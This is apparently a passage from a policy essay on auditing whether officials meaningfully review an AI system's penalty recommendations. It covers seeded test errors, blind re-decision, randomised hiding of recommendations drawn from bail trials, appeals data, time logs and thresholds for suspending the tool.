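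Seeded errors could also damage reviewers' trust. Penalty reviewers who feel tricked might start treating every strange file as a test, including real ones. The screeners at Buser's airport knew about the monitoring, and some other airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. To reduce the risk, the agency can tell its reviewers that seeded cases exist, roughly how many there are, and that the results won't affect their pay. Knowing about the tests makes reviewers more alert, as does seeing more errors. Adding 100 seeded errors to the agency's 1,000 files raises the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to nearly 14%, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. The agency would benefit from the extra vigilance, but it couldn't assume that the catch rate would last if the tests stopped.

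An agency can also use test results to see when reviewers' attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study in which busy screeners' hit rates began to fall after ten minutes, first by 2% and then faster. Penalty reviewers work more slowly, but an agency could compare the errors they catch in a quiet month and just before a deadline.

### Having a second official decide blind

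Seeded cases contain only the errors that the auditor thought of. If nobody at the agency knows that changed facility numbers cause trouble, nobody will plant that error. Reviewing a sample of real files can uncover it.

In a blind re-decision, a second official decides a randomly chosen case from the original records, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the two results differ, a third official examines the records and decides who was right. Most of the sample should come from files where the first reviewer agreed with the system, because those files contain the errors the reviewer missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of these agreements for rubber-stamping. The EDPS suggests sampling decision logs at a set rate, such as 10%, and periodically testing how operators decide without the system.

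At a 10% sampling rate, the illustrative agency would re-decide 100 files, of which about five would contain a wrong recommendation. That is enough for a rough estimate of the system's error rate, with an interval of about 2% to 11%. Five errors are too few for a useful estimate of the catch rate. If the first reviewers had caught two of them, the interval would run from 12% to 77%. Blind re-decision is therefore better for estimating the error rate, *e*, and discovering new kinds of error, while seeded cases are better for estimating the catch rate, *d*.

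The false-override rate is easier to estimate, because there are only about 30 overrides a year and the agency can re-examine them all. The second official should receive them mixed in with the random sample, so that nobody can tell which files are overrides. If ten turned out to be mistakes, *f* would be about 1%, with an interval of 0.6% to 1.9%. Even that range matters, because the break-even penalty is about $1 million when *f* is 2%, just above the top of the interval.

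The method has two drawbacks. If deciding a file without the AI's summary takes about 20 hours, as assumed earlier, 100 files cost $200,000, though some of that work could double as the unaided practice reviewers need to keep their skills. The second official can also make the same mistake as the first. If both search only under the current facility number, both will conclude that 14 reports are missing, and the agency will record the recommendation as correct. To catch such errors, the auditor should ask the company for its own copies in a few cases.

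### Hiding the recommendation at random

An agency can test whether the recommendation influences officials by hiding it from randomly chosen reviewers and comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who saw it. The test needs many files because one can rarely tell from a single penalty whether the recommendation influenced the official.

Researchers did this with a judge in the Dane County, Wisconsin, bail trial, which found no gain in accuracy from risk recommendations. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains the procedure. A court clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff calculated a risk score for every defendant. They gave the judge the score and the recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see which numbers were coming, so they could not steer cases into either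 group.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that a judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendations in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw them and 69.9% when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendations therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, give or take about four. An auditor who had only the 75.5% figure could overestimate how much the judge deferred to the algorithm.

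*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among defendants with the second-highest score for risk of new crime, 45% were released without cash bail when the recommendation was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Among all defendants, 28% faced new criminal charges or similar action when the recommendation was available and 27% when it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial also found no significant differences in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The researchers' best guess is that the scores did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people.

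A newer trial in Utah resembles penalty review more closely, because its judges decided from paper files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. Judges imposed cash bail against the recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the recommendation, and in 46.1% when they did. The recommendation again had a modest effect on decisions, but this doesn't show that the decisions improved.

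Penalties are easier to study than bail in one respect, because a third official can usually establish how many reports a factory filed. But few recommendations are wrong, which makes it hard to test how reviewers handle the wrong ones. Suppose that when a recommendation is wrong, reviewers reach the right result in 60% of cases if it is hidden from them and 40% if they see it. The agency would need about 95 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Collecting them from real files would take nearly four years, so the agency should run this comparison on cases seeded with wrong recommendations.

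A test can detect influence on discretionary amounts much sooner, because every file provides data. If officials' amounts typically vary by 20% of the recommended sum, a test that splits a year's 1,000 files evenly between two groups would probably detect an average shift of 3.5%.

The software can hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an initial decision, then reveal it before the penalty takes effect, so that no company loses the benefit of the AI's help. An agency that uses the model approval form already collects these initial decisions for every file. It can count how often reviewers changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the recommendation, and how often they changed a wrong decision to a right one.

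### Appeals and time logs

Agencies already have data on appeals, but it is a poor measure of error. Suppose the illustrative agency's reviewers approve 30 wrong penalties, half against large companies and half against small ones. If 80% of the large companies appeal and 20% of the small ones do, the agency will see 12 successful appeals from large companies and three from small ones. It might conclude that the system makes four times as many mistakes about large companies, when it makes the same number about both.

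*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that people may not appeal because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. It recommends also checking how accessible the process is, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction and whether a different person re-examines the case. Even a perfect appeals process would miss penalties that are too low, because no company appeals those.

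Each successful appeal is still useful because it identifies an error that a reviewer missed, and the auditor can turn that error into a realistic seeded case.

Time logs can show that a reviewer approved a file too quickly to have checked it, but they can't show that a reviewer did check it. If checking 24 reports takes two hours, someone who approved the file in ten minutes didn't check them all. But a file that was open for ten hours may have been open while the reviewer did other things. If the agency announces a minimum time, reviewers in a hurry will learn to leave files open until it has passed.

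A reviewer can do real work and still miss errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. A log of which records the reviewer searched is therefore better than a log of the time spent. In the factory's case, a search by company name is good evidence of a real check, while a search by only the current facility number is a warning sign.

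### What to publish, and when to stop

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if auditors accept justifications written afterwards. An agency should therefore commit in advance to what it will publish and which results will make it act.

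Each year, for each version of the AI system, the regulator could publish the number and total value of the recommendations, the override rate, and its estimates of *e*, *d* and *f* with intervals and case counts. It could add the median review time, the backlog, and appeals and reversals by company size. It should also describe the kinds of error it found and what it did about them, but keep the seeded cases and individual reviewers' scores confidential.

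*Human review*, guidance for auditors from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), supports setting limits in advance. The ICO asks organisations to document their sampling method, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and suggests a manual fallback process. The limits below are illustrative, and the samples are those described above.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One fault that could affect many files, such as changed facility numbers | Hold every penalty it could affect until someone has checked |
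| At least 11 wrong recommendations in a random sample of 100 | Suspend the tool for penalties above $100,000 and have officials decide them unaided |
| Blind officials right in at least 10 of 12 files where they and the first reviewers reached different results | The same |
| No more than 20 of 100 seeded errors caught | Give reviewers more time or a better screen, then test again |
| A new version of the AI system | Measure all three rates again |

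If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of containing 11 or more wrong recommendations, so the second rule will rarely suspend a sound tool. If the true rate is 15%, the rule will suspend the tool about nine times in ten. But if the rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, the rule will fail to suspend the tool more than half the time. An agency that wants to detect a doubling reliably needs a larger sample or a stricter limit, though a stricter limit will cause more false alarms.

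The third rule compares the AI and its reviewer with the realistic alternative, an official working alone. If both arrangements were equally accurate, the official working alone would be right in 10 or more of 12 disagreements only about 2% of the time. A tool that passes this test may be worth keeping even if it makes many mistakes. The EDPS is stricter and advises against using any system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful results.

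The fifth rule applies even when the new version seems about as accurate as the old one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's for both to reach the same reliability.

An agency that finds a low catch rate should first try to improve the review, and raise the threshold only if an outside auditor confirms that the rate is still low. The break-even formula seems to support raising it immediately. If reviewers caught 20 of 100 seeded errors, the interval for the catch rate would be 13% to 29%, and even at 29% review would pay for itself only for penalties above $200,000. But an agency that could raise its threshold on those grounds would gain from neglecting its reviewers, because the worse they did, the fewer files they would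 have to read. If the AI system does worse, so that *e* rises, and the agency keeps using it, more penalties need review.

The full programme would cost the illustrative agency about $350,000 a year in staff time, over a third of what it spends on review. Langer and colleagues recognise that tests like these may be too expensive for many organisations, and suggest starting with a checklist and testing only where its results are unclear. That would be risky for penalties, because reviewers who reject files at random would easily pass a checklist. A small agency would do better to spread the tests over three years or share seeded cases with other regulators.
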